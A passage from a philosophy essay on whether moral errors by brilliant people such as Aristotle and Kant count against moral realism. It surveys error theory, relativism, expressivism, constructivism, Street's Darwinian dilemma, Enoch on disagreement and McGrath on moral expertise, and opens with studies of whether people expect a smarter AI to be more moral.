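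Some of the studies defined intelligence much as Bostrom does, as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. Competence covered understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. In one study, participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after reading about a breakthrough that greatly increased his or its intelligence. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of moral motivation also rose, by about one standard deviation for OmegaAI and about half a standard deviation for Tom.

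The definition gave participants no reason to expect better motives, since being good at reaching one's goals is as useful to a cruel person as to a kind one. But greater intelligence did not always reassure people. In an earlier study, participants trusted OmegaAI more after its intelligence increased but did not think it any less dangerous.

These studies show what people expect, and people may sometimes be right. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems now tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, though they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training rather than to intelligence. People may also be right that intelligence and good morals tend to go together in humans, but it would be unwise to rely on this when judging a particular person. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, for example, scored high on an intelligence test, but it would have been a bad mistake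 to infer from his score that he wanted to avoid harming people.

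## How moral anti-realists explain the cases

Anti-realists have a simple explanation of why Caligula never reforms. He already knows every ordinary fact and has no contradictions to remove, so if there are no moral facts, he has nothing left to learn. An anti-realist can say much the same about Aristotle and Kant. Better information might have corrected what they believed about foreigners and Africans, but any disagreement that remained would be a difference in values, and neither side would be missing any facts.

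### The explanatory argument

This explanation becomes an argument for anti-realism when one adds a comparison with other subjects.

1. Where there are facts to find, ability and effort tend to reduce error.
2. In ethics, ability and effort correct false beliefs about ordinary facts and remove inconsistencies.
3. They leave people's basic values where they were.
4. The simplest explanation is that, beyond the ordinary facts and the inconsistencies, there is nothing to detect.
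5. So there are probably no objective moral facts.

If two astronomers disagree about how far away a star is, better telescopes and more careful arithmetic will bring their estimates together, because both are estimating the same distance. Aristotle and a modern opponent of slavery, however, could agree about exactly who can deliberate and still disagree about whether anyone may own the few people who cannot, and it is hard to say what further observation would resolve that disagreement.

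The conclusion is only probable, because step 4 is an inference to the best explanation and other explanations are possible. For example, there could be moral facts that nobody can detect, just as there is a fact about what Socrates ate on his tenth birthday that nobody can now discover. But a realist who says this gives up the claim that capable reasoners can discover moral facts.

Step 3 is the hardest to support. It is true of Caligula because his inventor stipulated it. No real person has lost all his false beliefs, so nobody has observed which values would remain. Step 1 also has exceptions. Able philosophers have argued about free will for centuries without agreeing, yet few people conclude that there is no fact about whether we have it. Philosophers disagree about moral realism too, so if lasting disagreement among able people showed that a question had no answer, there would be no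 fact about whether anti-realism is true.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). In passages that Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* reproduces, he starts from the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and classes within a society. He admits that this variation is merely "a fact of anthropology" and proves nothing by itself, so his argument depends on how we explain it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* adds that moral disagreements are often unusually hard to resolve. The course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) draw a crude contrast, claiming that all cultures agree on physics and mathematics but go on disagreeing about ethics.

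Mackie thought it more likely that moral opinions reflect "ways of life" than that they reflect perceptions of objective values. A realist has to say that different societies perceive the same values, most of them badly. In Mackie's example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way around. On his account, Aristotle's opinion of slavery came from living in a city where slaves did much of the work, rather than from examining slavery and misperceiving whether it was just.

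Mackie's idea that people's moral views reflect their way of life does more to explain why Aristotle accepted slavery than why others rejected it. The Greek jurists who objected to enslaving prisoners lived much as he did, and Herder had been Kant's student. A follower of Mackie can reply that critics usually extend a rule their society already accepts, as opponents of slavery did when they used Kant's formula of humanity to condemn it.

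Realists can also attribute much of the variation to people applying shared principles in different circumstances or with different beliefs about the facts. Mackie answered that people do not usually derive their moral judgements from principles, and that particular acts simply strike them as right or wrong. Kant is a good example, because he had a principle that protected everyone, yet his opinion of plantation slavery did not come from it. But this supports anti-realism only slightly, because if people had a faculty for perceiving moral facts, we would also expect particular acts to strike them directly as right or wrong.

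### What each view implies about Aristotle and Caligula

Anti-realists agree that no objective moral fact escaped Aristotle or Caligula. They disagree about whether either man was wrong in some other sense.

| View | Aristotle's claim that slavery is just for some people | Caligula's claim that torturing people is worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Error theory | Untrue, but so is the claim that slavery is unjust | Untrue, but so is the claim that torture is wrong |
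| Relativism | False by modern standards, but perhaps true by his own | False by our standards, but true by his own |
| Expressivism | Wrong, in the opinion of anyone who opposes slavery | Wrong, in the opinion of anyone who opposes torture |
| Constructivism | Probably mistaken, given his other values | Possibly correct for him, given his other values |

### Error theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates Mackie's case for error theory into two steps. He first argues that when we call something wrong, we mean that there is an objective demand not to do it, whatever anyone wants. He then argues that no such demands exist. On this view, Aristotle and his critics were like people arguing about whether unicorns are white. One side may have known more about related facts, but neither said anything true about right and wrong.

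An error theorist can still find fault with Aristotle, because his beliefs about foreigners were factually false. Mackie also allowed that something can objectively meet or fail a given standard, so it can be true that Athenian slavery failed the standard of equal respect. But he denied that anyone is objectively required to adopt that standard. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes the usual label for Mackie, arguing that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind.

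Many people will find the verdict on Aristotle's critics unbelievable. We are much surer that slavery is wrong than we are of any philosophical theory about what the world contains, so a theory that implies slavery isn't wrong is probably mistaken. Error theorists reply that strong intuitions can mislead everyone. The encyclopedia mentions a common belief that a ball shot out of a curved tube will keep curving. It goes straight, and nobody counts the intuition against physics. But we can watch a ball leave a tube, whereas no experiment shows that slavery isn't wrong. Error theorists therefore have to explain why we would feel so sure even if nothing were morally wrong.

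### Relativism

To a relativist, whether Aristotle was right depends on whose standards we use. "The standards of ancient Athens" is too vague, since some Greeks thought slavery unjust and nobody recorded what most slaves thought. By his own standards, Aristotle was wrong about most of the slavery around him, because he thought it unjust to enslave people who can deliberate. He may have been right about people who cannot. Caligula's case is simpler, because his own standards support torture.

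Erdur's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* describes the usual objection to views that make morality depend on what people think. If approval made things right, slavery and genocide would be permissible wherever most people approved of them. The critics say that such a world would be full of corrupt people, and that genocide would still be wrong there.

A relativist can agree that slavery would be wrong by our standards even in a world where it was popular. By those standards, slavery is wrong because of what it does to slaves, and popularity doesn't change what it does to them. But a slaveholder in that world could condemn us by his own standards, and the relativist must allow that he would be just as correct by his standards as we are by ours.

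Erdur accepts the objection but thinks realists have a similar problem. She takes the question about a world that approves of genocide as asking *why* genocide is wrong, and our disapproval is clearly not the reason. But realists think the ultimate reason is that an independent moral reality makes it wrong, and she finds this just as irrelevant. One might reasonably say that genocide is wrong because of what happens to the victims. Realists can agree, but reply that they are explaining something else, namely what it is for anything to be wrong. If that answer works for realists, though, some anti-realists can use it too.

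### Expressivism

Expressivists can condemn Aristotle and Caligula without adding "by our standards". Simon Blackburn, whose view Erdur discusses, thinks that "the wrongness of cruelty depends on our attitudes" is itself a moral claim, and a bad one, because it implies that our disapproval is part of what makes cruelty wrong. Expressivists who reject that claim can say that slavery was wrong in Athens whatever the Athenians thought, and thereby express opposition to slavery even where people accept it.

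Expressivism also fits our unease about deferring to moral experts. Most of us will believe a geologist about plate tectonics, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we are much less comfortable with someone who adopts a moral opinion just because an expert holds it. That makes sense if a moral opinion is an attitude a person has to feel for himself. But the historical cases suggest another reason for caution, which a realist can accept: the expert may be wrong. A student in Königsberg in the 1780s might well have chosen Kant as his expert, and Kant would have taught him that some races were fit only to be slaves.

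Aristotle's defence of slavery raises the Frege–Geach problem for anti-realists who think moral claims only express approval or disapproval. He argues in part that if some people benefit from having a master, it is just to own them, and that some people do benefit, so it is just to own them. A premise is false, but the argument is valid, which means the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If "it is just to own them" only expresses approval, it is hard to see how it can be true or false, or what it means in an "if" sentence, where the speaker need not approve of anything.

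Blackburn's *quasi-realism*, which tries to let expressivists speak of moral truth, is also meant to solve this problem. Critics worry that an expressivist who can say slavery is objectively wrong, and would be wrong whatever anyone thought, seems to have become a realist.

Realists and expressivists may still differ in how they explain moral opinions. A realist may think that some people came to oppose slavery partly because they detected its injustice. An expressivist explains their opposition by their feelings, upbringing and reasoning, and agrees with them that slavery is unjust. If so, an expressivist who calls Aristotle mistaken expresses his own opposition to slavery without explaining why Aristotle defended it.

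### Constructivism

The constructivist Sharon Street thinks that a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that he has this reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgements about reasons. This scrutiny results in *reflective equilibrium*, where he has adjusted his judgements to fit the facts and one another. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) uses the example of a man who thinks he should treat people worse because they belong to an "out-group". If he would give up that opinion in reflective equilibrium, he is mistaken now, even though the standard comes from his own values.

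By this test, Aristotle was mistaken about most Athenian slavery, but perhaps not about owning people who really cannot deliberate. His inconsistencies are harder to deal with. For example, one of his analogies implies that natural slaves should have a king rather than an owner. If he could reach a stable set of values either by giving up slavery or by dropping the analogy, a constructivist has to say which set counts or accept that the question has no answer.

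Constructivists disagree about whether a perfectly coherent Caligula could exist. Kantian constructivists derive morality from what it is to be a rational agent, so they think moral obligations bind every rational being, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains. If they are right, he could not exist, and the cruel man we imagine must have made a mistake in his reasoning. Humean constructivists, including Street, think that values depend on where each agent starts, so they accept that he could exist and would have reason to torture people.

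The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought this repugnant, and preferred realism because it supports our conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog series about Street's response to him, lists her four replies:

- Hardly any actual person could have values as coherent as Caligula's.
- If we could imagine him in full detail, his having a reason to torture would probably seem less strange.
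- His reason would not be a reason for us, so we could still condemn him.
- We would be entitled to stop him.

The last two replies show that Humean constructivists can oppose Caligula as firmly as anyone, but they do not answer Dworkin's objection that, on their view, Caligula would be making no mistake. The reply about coherence is more useful for the historical cases, where the villains had many conflicting beliefs. But greater coherence would not always have corrected their values, since a Nazi who felt guilty about dismissing a Jewish colleague could become more coherent by losing the guilt.

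Street also considers whether constructivism refutes itself. Aristotle thought that slavery was just *by nature*, whatever anyone's values were. If that realist conviction survived scrutiny in light of his other judgements, a constructivist would seem to have to accept it. In *Objectivity and Truth*, she answers that it could not survive, because anyone who asks where their values came from will find that realism cannot explain why those values are true.

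### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument for this answer starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to protect their children and to help those who have helped them. Street asks us to imagine creatures who think they have reason to harm their children and that kindness deserves punishment, and such creatures would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

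She thinks we inherit basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than ready-made moral opinions, and that culture and reflection build on these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and our considered moral opinions would have been very different.

A realist has to say how these evolutionary influences relate to the moral facts. Street argues that if there is no relation, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. Most of our moral beliefs would then probably be false.

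Street accepts that reflection has changed what people value, but she doubts that it would correct values that were mostly wrong to begin with. She argues that we can only test some of our values against others, together with the ordinary facts, so we would be sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". This would explain why great intelligence need not bring moral insight. A more intelligent person would test their values more thoroughly, but would still be testing them against values from the same source.

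The realist can instead say that there is a relation, because our ancestors survived partly by recognising moral truths. Parfit suggested to Street that natural selection might have given human beings an ability to respond to reasons, just as it gave cheetahs their speed. She calls this the tracking account. It competes with a simpler explanation, the adaptive link account, on which certain values spread because they made our ancestors behave in useful ways. Parents who thought they should feed their children fed them, and more of those children survived, whether or not the parents were right.

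Street has three objections to the tracking account. It adds moral truths that the explanation does not need. It leaves unclear how recognising those truths would have helped anyone, since overlooking a moral truth does not endanger a person in the way that overlooking a cliff does. It also explains less about what people actually value. This third objection is especially relevant to Aristotle, Kant and the Nazi professors. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This tendency may have benefited our ancestors by directing their help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks that outsiders matter equally cannot say that the tendency developed because it was correct.

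In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account against its main objections. A realist can at least say that a tracking ability need not be perfect. Human eyesight evolved to detect real objects and still produces optical illusions, so contempt for outsiders might be the moral equivalent of an illusion. But we have to rely on some of our moral tendencies to decide which others are illusions, because we have no independent check like the ruler we can use on an optical illusion.

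Anti-realists avoid the dilemma because they do not think our values had to match an independent truth. Constructivists think our values came first, and that moral truths are what those values imply once we have thought them through.

### How unlikely it is that we are right

Street, quoted in the blog post *Moral Lottery* (2011), compares having true values to winning a lottery. She thinks that if there is an independent truth about what matters, we are probably among the losers, along with the coherent Caligula and an equally coherent person who lives to count blades of grass.

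According to the post, we don't have to give every coherent system of values the same chance of being true. If there were 1,000 such systems and exactly one was true, equal odds would give ours a 0.1% chance. We know that every lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how a lottery works, but we know nothing of the kind about values. Someone might be 90% confident that torture is bad and divide the other 10% among the remaining systems.

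But Caligula could be equally confident in his own system, and neither side can show that the other has the wrong odds without relying on its own values. Hopster (2019) argues that the force of Street's challenge depends on which judgements we count as ones we could have made. The chance that our values are right looks tiny if we include every conceivable set of values, but better if we include only those that social creatures like us might have had. He concludes that the challenge threatens some versions of realism, but not realism in general.

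### Whether reasoning can outgrow its origins

Realists also reply that natural selection gave us a general capacity to reason, which we can use for things that did not help our ancestors. Understanding how stars burn did not help anyone survive in the Stone Age, yet humans now do astrophysics. Perhaps we discovered moral truths in the same way.

Street thinks that if this general capacity had nothing to do with the moral truths, it would be an extraordinary fluke for it to grasp them. Nobody believes that the human eye, in its present form, arose as an accidental result of selection for something else, and she thinks an ability to recognise independent moral truths would have to be similarly specialised. If the capacity included some basic moral insight from the beginning, the realist has to explain how our ancestors got that insight, which leads back to the tracking account.

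The comparison with the eye assumes that moral insight requires a special faculty, which many realists deny. They may think it requires only ordinary reasoning about how to live. But then Caligula is hard for them to explain, because his ordinary reasoning is perfect.

Astrophysics is also an easier case because scientists could build on our ancestors' simple beliefs about distance, weight and fire. Those beliefs were often roughly true, since false ones could get people killed. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether our ancestors' moral beliefs were roughly true.

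Harvard University's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) presents a common objection to Street, that her argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped our judgements about what we have reason to *believe*. If that rules out facts about what we ought to do that are independent of our attitudes, it should also rule out such facts about what we ought to believe. Whether fossils gave someone a reason to accept evolution would then depend on that person's attitudes, which many philosophers find absurd. Street thinks her argument probably does extend this far. Someone who cannot accept that conclusion has good reason to doubt the original argument, but does not yet have an explanation of where it goes wrong.

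Realists often cite pain as something we plainly recognise as bad. Street asks what they mean by pain. If it is just a certain sensation, a patient might take a drug that made him enjoy it, and it is hard to believe that he would still have a reason to stop it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person feeling it dislikes it, its badness depends partly on his attitude. A realist can accept this and say that the badness need only be independent of our *judgements*. A man in agony has a reason to want it to stop even if he has convinced himself that pain is unimportant. But Street is discussing only whether pain is bad for the person who feels it, so settling the matter would not show that Caligula has a reason to spare his victims.

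### What explains one person's opinion

Street says in a note that natural selection can explain why a tendency is common in a population, but not why a particular person holds a particular opinion. Aristotle and the Greeks who thought slavery unjust had the same evolutionary past, so that past cannot explain why they disagreed. Maclure, who also defends Humean constructivism, thinks anti-realists must supplement the evolutionary explanation with the history of how people developed moral practices together.

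An anti-realist has to explain Aristotle's views by mentioning his slaves, the needs of his ideal city, his theory of climate and his tendency to notice evidence that supported it, and Kant's views by mentioning Tobin and the travel books. A realist would cite the same influences but add that they hid an objective moral fact.

That makes his explanation simpler, but we can often explain a mistake without saying much about the truth. Historians explain why chemists believed in phlogiston by describing what the chemists saw and were taught. Facts about combustion still played a part, because candles did go out in sealed jars. An anti-realist can fairly ask what part the injustice of slavery played in Aristotle's thinking.

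Naturalist realists, who think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, have a possible answer. Aristotle advised masters to promise their slaves freedom, a promise that would make them work harder only if they wanted to run their own lives. If the injustice of slavery consists partly in frustrating that wish, then that injustice affected what Aristotle saw and even what he recommended, although he did not recognise it as injustice. Street replies that this only moves the problem. We have to rely on our existing values to decide whether injustice consists in frustrating people's wish to be free or in upsetting a natural order of rulers and ruled, and Aristotle would have relied on his.

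## Whether the cases show that moral facts cannot be discovered

A realist who believes in discoverable moral facts has to explain why people as able as Aristotle and Kant missed them, and why anyone since would have done better. David Enoch, who holds that moral truths are fully objective and irreducible to natural facts, thinks the first problem is much less serious than most people suppose. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch 2008) lists many ordinary causes of moral error. Moral questions can be complicated, and people reason carelessly. Many find it hard to imagine being in someone else's position, or do not want to. Their interests bias them, and other people manipulate them.

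### How realists explain the errors

Each historical case has several such causes. Aristotle had false beliefs about foreigners, owned slaves and planned a city that needed them. Kant had little to gain from plantation slavery, but he had never lived among the people he ranked, and many Europeans around him took their own superiority for granted. The German professors could expect promotion if they cooperated.

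Enoch thinks self-interest is an especially powerful explanation of moral disagreement. His example is Peter Singer and Peter Unger's argument that we should give almost all our money to famine relief and that failing to do so is almost as bad as murder. Even if they are right, it is easy to see why hardly anyone agrees, because agreeing means either giving up most of what one owns or admitting to being a horrible person. Mathematicians seldom face such a choice when they disagree about a theorem, which may be why they disagree less. People disagree much more about scientific questions that threaten their interests or religion, as evolution does for creationists.

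Anti-realists can also say that interests shape moral opinions, so this explanation is no evidence for realism, as Enoch acknowledges. If convenience casts doubt on Aristotle's view of slavery, it may also cast doubt on ours, since a modern office worker gives up nothing by condemning slavery. A realist can answer that someone with no stake in slavery is better placed to judge it, like a referee who has not bet on the match. An anti-realist will object that this comparison assumes there is a fact about whether slavery is wrong, as there is about whether the ball crossed the line.

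Upbringing can mislead even people who reason well. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, explains one way this happens in *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. When a wrong is common, many otherwise good people commit it, which is some evidence that it is not wrong. A sensible person in a slave society therefore has a reason to think slavery is acceptable, apart from any wish to think so.

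Enoch doesn't think false beliefs about ordinary facts explain every moral error. He doubts that a Nazi would join the human rights movement after lessons on the physiology of pain and the psychology of humiliation. A realist therefore has to allow for people who know the facts and still fail to see what is wrong. Lack of sympathy might explain some of these failures, since a man can know that his victim is suffering without giving it any weight, as Caligula would in the extreme case.

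Some realists add that certain moral questions have no definite answer. Enoch is wary of relying on this. If there is no definite answer to whether abortion is permissible, then those who say it definitely is and those who say it definitely is not are both wrong, and the realist must explain two errors instead of one.

### Which arguments from disagreement the cases support

Enoch distinguishes ten arguments that people often treat as one, "the argument from disagreement". Errors by brilliant people are far more relevant to some of these arguments than to others.

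| Argument against realism | What the cases add |
|---|---|
| Many Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, so there is no fact about whether it is wrong | Nothing, because the Greeks may have been mistaken |
| If there were moral facts, anyone who understood them would accept them | Strong support, because Aristotle understood the claim that slavery is unjust and rejected it |
| Moral opinions vary because they reflect ways of life and not objective facts | Some support, though bias and upbringing could also explain the variation |
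| Wide agreement would have been evidence of moral facts, and there is too little of it | Some support, but this removes only one reason for being a realist |
| People can disagree about morality when neither has made any mistake | Little, because the historical figures made many mistakes |

The argument about understanding is a problem only for realists who think moral truths are *self-evident* in the strong sense that nobody can understand them and still doubt them. That view is close to the guarantee claim. Enoch rejects it, but accepts that realists who do so must explain in some other way how people know moral truths.

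*Moral Knowledge* (Phillips 2020), a review of McGrath's book of the same name, discusses her comparison between "slavery is unjust" and "1+1=2". Both now seem obvious, but countless people who fully understood the claim about slavery once thought it plainly false. Phillips suggests that simpler claims are better candidates for self-evidence, such as the claim that if an action causes pain, that is a reason not to do it. Aristotle could have accepted this and still defended slavery by saying that other reasons outweighed the pain. A realist can therefore hold that some moral claims are self-evident and still expect highly intelligent people to make serious moral errors.

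Enoch considers disagreements in which neither side seems to have made a mistake. He imagines two careful, sober people who do the same long calculation and get different results. We assume that one of them made a mistake, even if we can't find it, because we already believe that the calculation has one right answer. A realist can say the same when two thoughtful people disagree about morality. But this reply doesn't help someone who hasn't yet decided whether there are moral facts, and Enoch concedes that for such a person, these disagreements count somewhat against realism.

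He also thinks that arguments from disagreement tend to undermine themselves, because an anti-realist would have to say that a person can reject gender equality without any error in reasoning, but that anyone who rejects the anti-realist's argument has made one.

In *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, Horn (2014) agrees that several popular arguments from disagreement fail, but argues that one kind of deep moral disagreement would prevent us from having justified beliefs about objective moral facts, even if such facts exist. Realism would then lose most of its appeal, because nobody could tell which moral beliefs were true. Most of the historical cases are poor examples of deep disagreement because they relied so heavily on false beliefs about foreigners, Africans or Jews. The best candidate is Aristotle's view that it is just to own people who really cannot deliberate, which does not rely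 on such a false belief.

### Brilliant people who were wrong about plain facts

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later the Peace Prize. From 1970 he told the public that large doses of vitamin C would prevent colds, and he later claimed that they helped people with cancer live longer. Trials found that taking the vitamin regularly makes colds slightly shorter but does not stop most people from catching them. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic found that high doses by mouth did not help patients with advanced cancer. Pauling disputed the results and kept recommending the vitamin.

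Kary Mullis won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for inventing the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that laboratories now use to measure how much HIV is in a patient's blood. He denied that HIV causes AIDS. Drugs that suppress the virus have since kept millions of people alive.

Nobody infers from these errors that there are no facts about what vitamin C does or what causes AIDS, or that humans cannot discover them. So it is a bad argument to say that if there were moral facts, a mind as good as Kant's would have found them.

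The comparison also fails in other ways. Pauling and Mullis disagreed with most experts, who had evidence against them, whereas many educated people shared Aristotle's and Kant's prejudices. Doctors who bled their patients are a closer parallel, because the best-trained people in Europe shared that mistake for centuries. Pauling and Mullis were also chemists giving opinions on medicine, while Aristotle and Kant were wrong about a subject to which they had made some of the greatest contributions.

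The most important difference is how we know that the chemists were wrong. Someone who knows no biochemistry can count the survivors in each group of a trial, and people with opposite theories will get the same numbers. Counting the dead on a sugar plantation shows how deadly slavery was, but Aristotle could have accepted the figure and still said that enslaving some people was just. The medical cases therefore give us no reason to think that there are moral facts.

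McGrath (2025), in *Ethics*, contrasts morality with the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. We can easily accept that humans may never be able to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but it seems odd to many people that nobody could find out how to live. Anti-realists can explain this, because they think morality depends on us. McGrath asks whether realists have any reason to expect moral facts to be easier to discover than mathematical ones. If they have none, Kant's errors are no more surprising than a great mathematician's failure to prove a theorem. But realists then have to explain why so many people feel sure they already know the basic moral truths.

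### What one case should do to our confidence

An example with invented numbers shows how much a single case might matter. Suppose someone is 60% confident that capable reasoners can discover moral facts. The other 40% covers the possibilities that there are no moral facts and that nobody can discover them. She then learns that a brilliant person, chosen at random, holds a view she finds repugnant. She thinks the probability of this was 20% if moral facts are discoverable and 30% if they are not.

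1. The probability that there are discoverable facts and the person holds the view is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.
2. The probability that there are no such facts and the person holds the view is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.
3. These are equal, so her confidence in discoverable moral facts falls from 60% to 50%.

If she had thought that ability *guarantees* moral insight, she would have expected almost no brilliant person to hold a repugnant view. Suppose she had put the probability at 0.01, to allow for the chance that she had misjudged the person's ability or the view. The result of the first step is then 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, and her confidence falls to 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.12), or about 5%.

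That collapse comes from the guarantee, so she could give up the guarantee and keep the moral facts. The table shows what happens if she takes both possibilities seriously from the start.

| Possibility | Confidence before | Probability of the repugnant view | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverable moral facts, which ability only helps people to find | 50% | 0.2 | 45% |
| Discoverable moral facts, which ability guarantees finding | 10% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
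| No discoverable moral facts | 40% | 0.3 | 54% |

The case almost rules out the guarantee but only slightly weakens the more modest view. How much it weakens that view depends on the gap between 0.2 and 0.3, and nobody knows the real figures. A realist who thinks moral discovery is slow and difficult might use 0.28 instead of 0.2. In the simpler version, her confidence would then fall only from 60% to about 58%.

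### Why ten cases are not ten times the evidence

Repeating the calculation for each new name wrongly treats each case as independent evidence, as if knowing one person's view gave no clue to the next person's. With the original figures, six brilliant people with repugnant views would then reduce confidence in discoverable moral facts from 60% to about 12%, and ten would reduce it to 2.5%.

The cases share causes. The German philosophers who joined the Nazi party lived under the same government, read the same newspapers and wanted the same jobs. Once we know that many of them joined, we would expect another to have joined whether or not moral facts can be discovered. If the probability that the next philosopher joined is 0.80 if moral facts can be discovered and 0.82 if they can't, learning that he joined lowers someone's confidence that they can be discovered from 50% to 49.4%. Hume and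 Kant are not fully independent either, because Kant repeated Hume's claim about Black people.

The famous cases also became famous because they are striking. Centuries of history would almost certainly contain some of them whether or not moral facts can be discovered, so finding them should hardly change how confident anyone is about that question. A list of them also leaves out brilliant people who saw a wrong before most others did. McGrath mentions Jeremy Bentham on the treatment of animals and John Stuart Mill on the position of women.

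A fairer test would be to choose people before looking at their opinions. Schwitzgebel did this in his count of German philosophers, choosing them by their qualifications, but this method cannot remove the shared causes of their opinions.

Neither problem rescues the guarantee claim, since a single clear case is enough to refute it.

### Whether history shows people discovering moral facts

Moral improvement over time might be evidence that moral facts can be discovered. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that people have slowly been discovering that liberal values are correct. He uses "liberal" broadly, to mean recognizing people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing needless violence and coercion.

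Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Slavery is illegal everywhere. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

Huemer doubts that anti-realists can explain these changes in moral attitudes. Racial segregation became disreputable in America within a few decades, far too fast for natural selection. Culture can change that quickly, but this does not explain why attitudes to war, torture, slavery and women all moved in the same direction in so many countries. Huemer thinks ethics has developed in a similar way to science, where people who began with very different beliefs about the origin of the Earth or the causes of disease came to agree as evidence accumulated.

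On his account, nobody has to see the whole truth at once. At any time, some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought atheists had no reason to keep their oaths. Once people accepted Locke's position, it was easier for others to see that atheists should be tolerated too.

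Huemer thinks reformers tend to succeed because people who can see the flaws in custom also tend to be intelligent and reflective, and these traits help them become writers, professors and leaders. This is a version of the tendency claim, but he does not test it. Aristotle and Kant would be exceptions, since each used his intelligence to answer critics who were closer to the truth.

Hopster replies that anti-realists can explain the trend better. The changes influenced one another, so it is no great coincidence that they went the same way. Campaigners against racism and campaigners for women's rights both appealed to equal rights, and countries copied and pressured one another. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after the Second World War. Many societies also became richer and more industrial, so they faced similar problems, which often have similar solutions.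 Most countries have adopted the metric system too, and that does not show that the metre is the objectively correct unit of length.

Hopster also points out that people had condemned slavery long before abolitionists succeeded, and attributes the abolitionists' success partly to the rise of wage labour, which offered a practical alternative. But a realist who blames self-interest for moral error would also expect people to judge slavery more accurately once they could manage without it, so the timing of abolition is not clear evidence for either side.

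According to Hopster, reasoning played a part because people want to be consistent. Someone who thinks men should have the vote must either find a relevant difference between men and women or accept that women should have it too. Hopster admits that consistency can also make people *less* inclusive, and thinks other causes, such as excluded groups joining the discussion, helped decide whether people became more or less inclusive.

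*From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan 2021) summarises a different explanation, from Nathan Cofnas. Most people in a hierarchy dislike how those above them treat them, so they press for something better. As societies become safer and richer, people also find it easier to empathise with others. Cofnas thinks that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks objective moral facts, so we should expect the trend whether or not such facts exist. If the trend is equally likely either way, it should not change our confidence in moral facts.

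Arvan accepts this as a reply to Huemer, but thinks the same history supports another kind of realism, on which moral truths are truths about what serves people's ends in the long run. Slaves have an obvious interest in ending slavery, and when they rebel, their masters acquire an interest in ending it too. On this view, the people in Cofnas's story were discovering moral truths. But Arvan's theory makes moral truth depend on what people want, so it is closer to constructivism than to the realism Huemer and Enoch defend. He also admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from oppression all their lives, and that it is controversial whether moral requirements would then apply to them. His theory may therefore not imply that a contented slaveholder did wrong.

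Realists do not need the argument from progress. Enoch thinks the best reason to be a realist is that we cannot sincerely deliberate about what to do unless we believe there are truths about what we ought to do. He concedes that realism would be somewhat more plausible if moral agreement also supported it.

### Whether to defer to brilliant people

Even if some people are better than others at finding moral facts, it may be hard to tell who they are. Expressivists can easily explain why people are uneasy about deferring to moral experts, but McGrath presented this unease as a puzzle for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, she describes a driver who turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction, which seems reasonable. She also describes a man whose only reason for thinking that eating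 meat is wrong is that his wife says so. He knows everything she knows about farming, and eating meat still seems fine to him. His reason sounds odd, but it is not obvious why it should if there are moral facts that some people judge better than others.

McGrath thinks the problem is identifying the experts. We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains, whatever theory the forecaster uses. To decide whether a utilitarian or a Kantian gives better moral advice, we have to use our own moral judgement, so we have no independent check.

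The people who most need moral advice have the most trouble recognizing who could give it. Someone with no sense of direction can still notice which of his friends never gets lost, but a slaveholder looking for a moral expert would probably have chosen someone who approved of slavery.

McGrath accepts that we have some evidence. Unrest is some sign that a society is unjust. If I have often disagreed with a friend and later come to share her view, I have some reason to trust her the next time. But a brilliant talker could build up the same record by being persuasive rather than right. Being right about one moral question also does not make someone reliable about others. Mill, for example, was ahead of his time on women's rights but condoned colonialism.

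Formal qualifications are no better guide. Singer proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts and theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course could meet these conditions, and that professors who meet them fully still contradict one another.

Consistency does not guarantee correct moral beliefs either. Phillips discusses McGrath's example of someone who makes all his beliefs fit the conviction that we must occasionally kill people at random.

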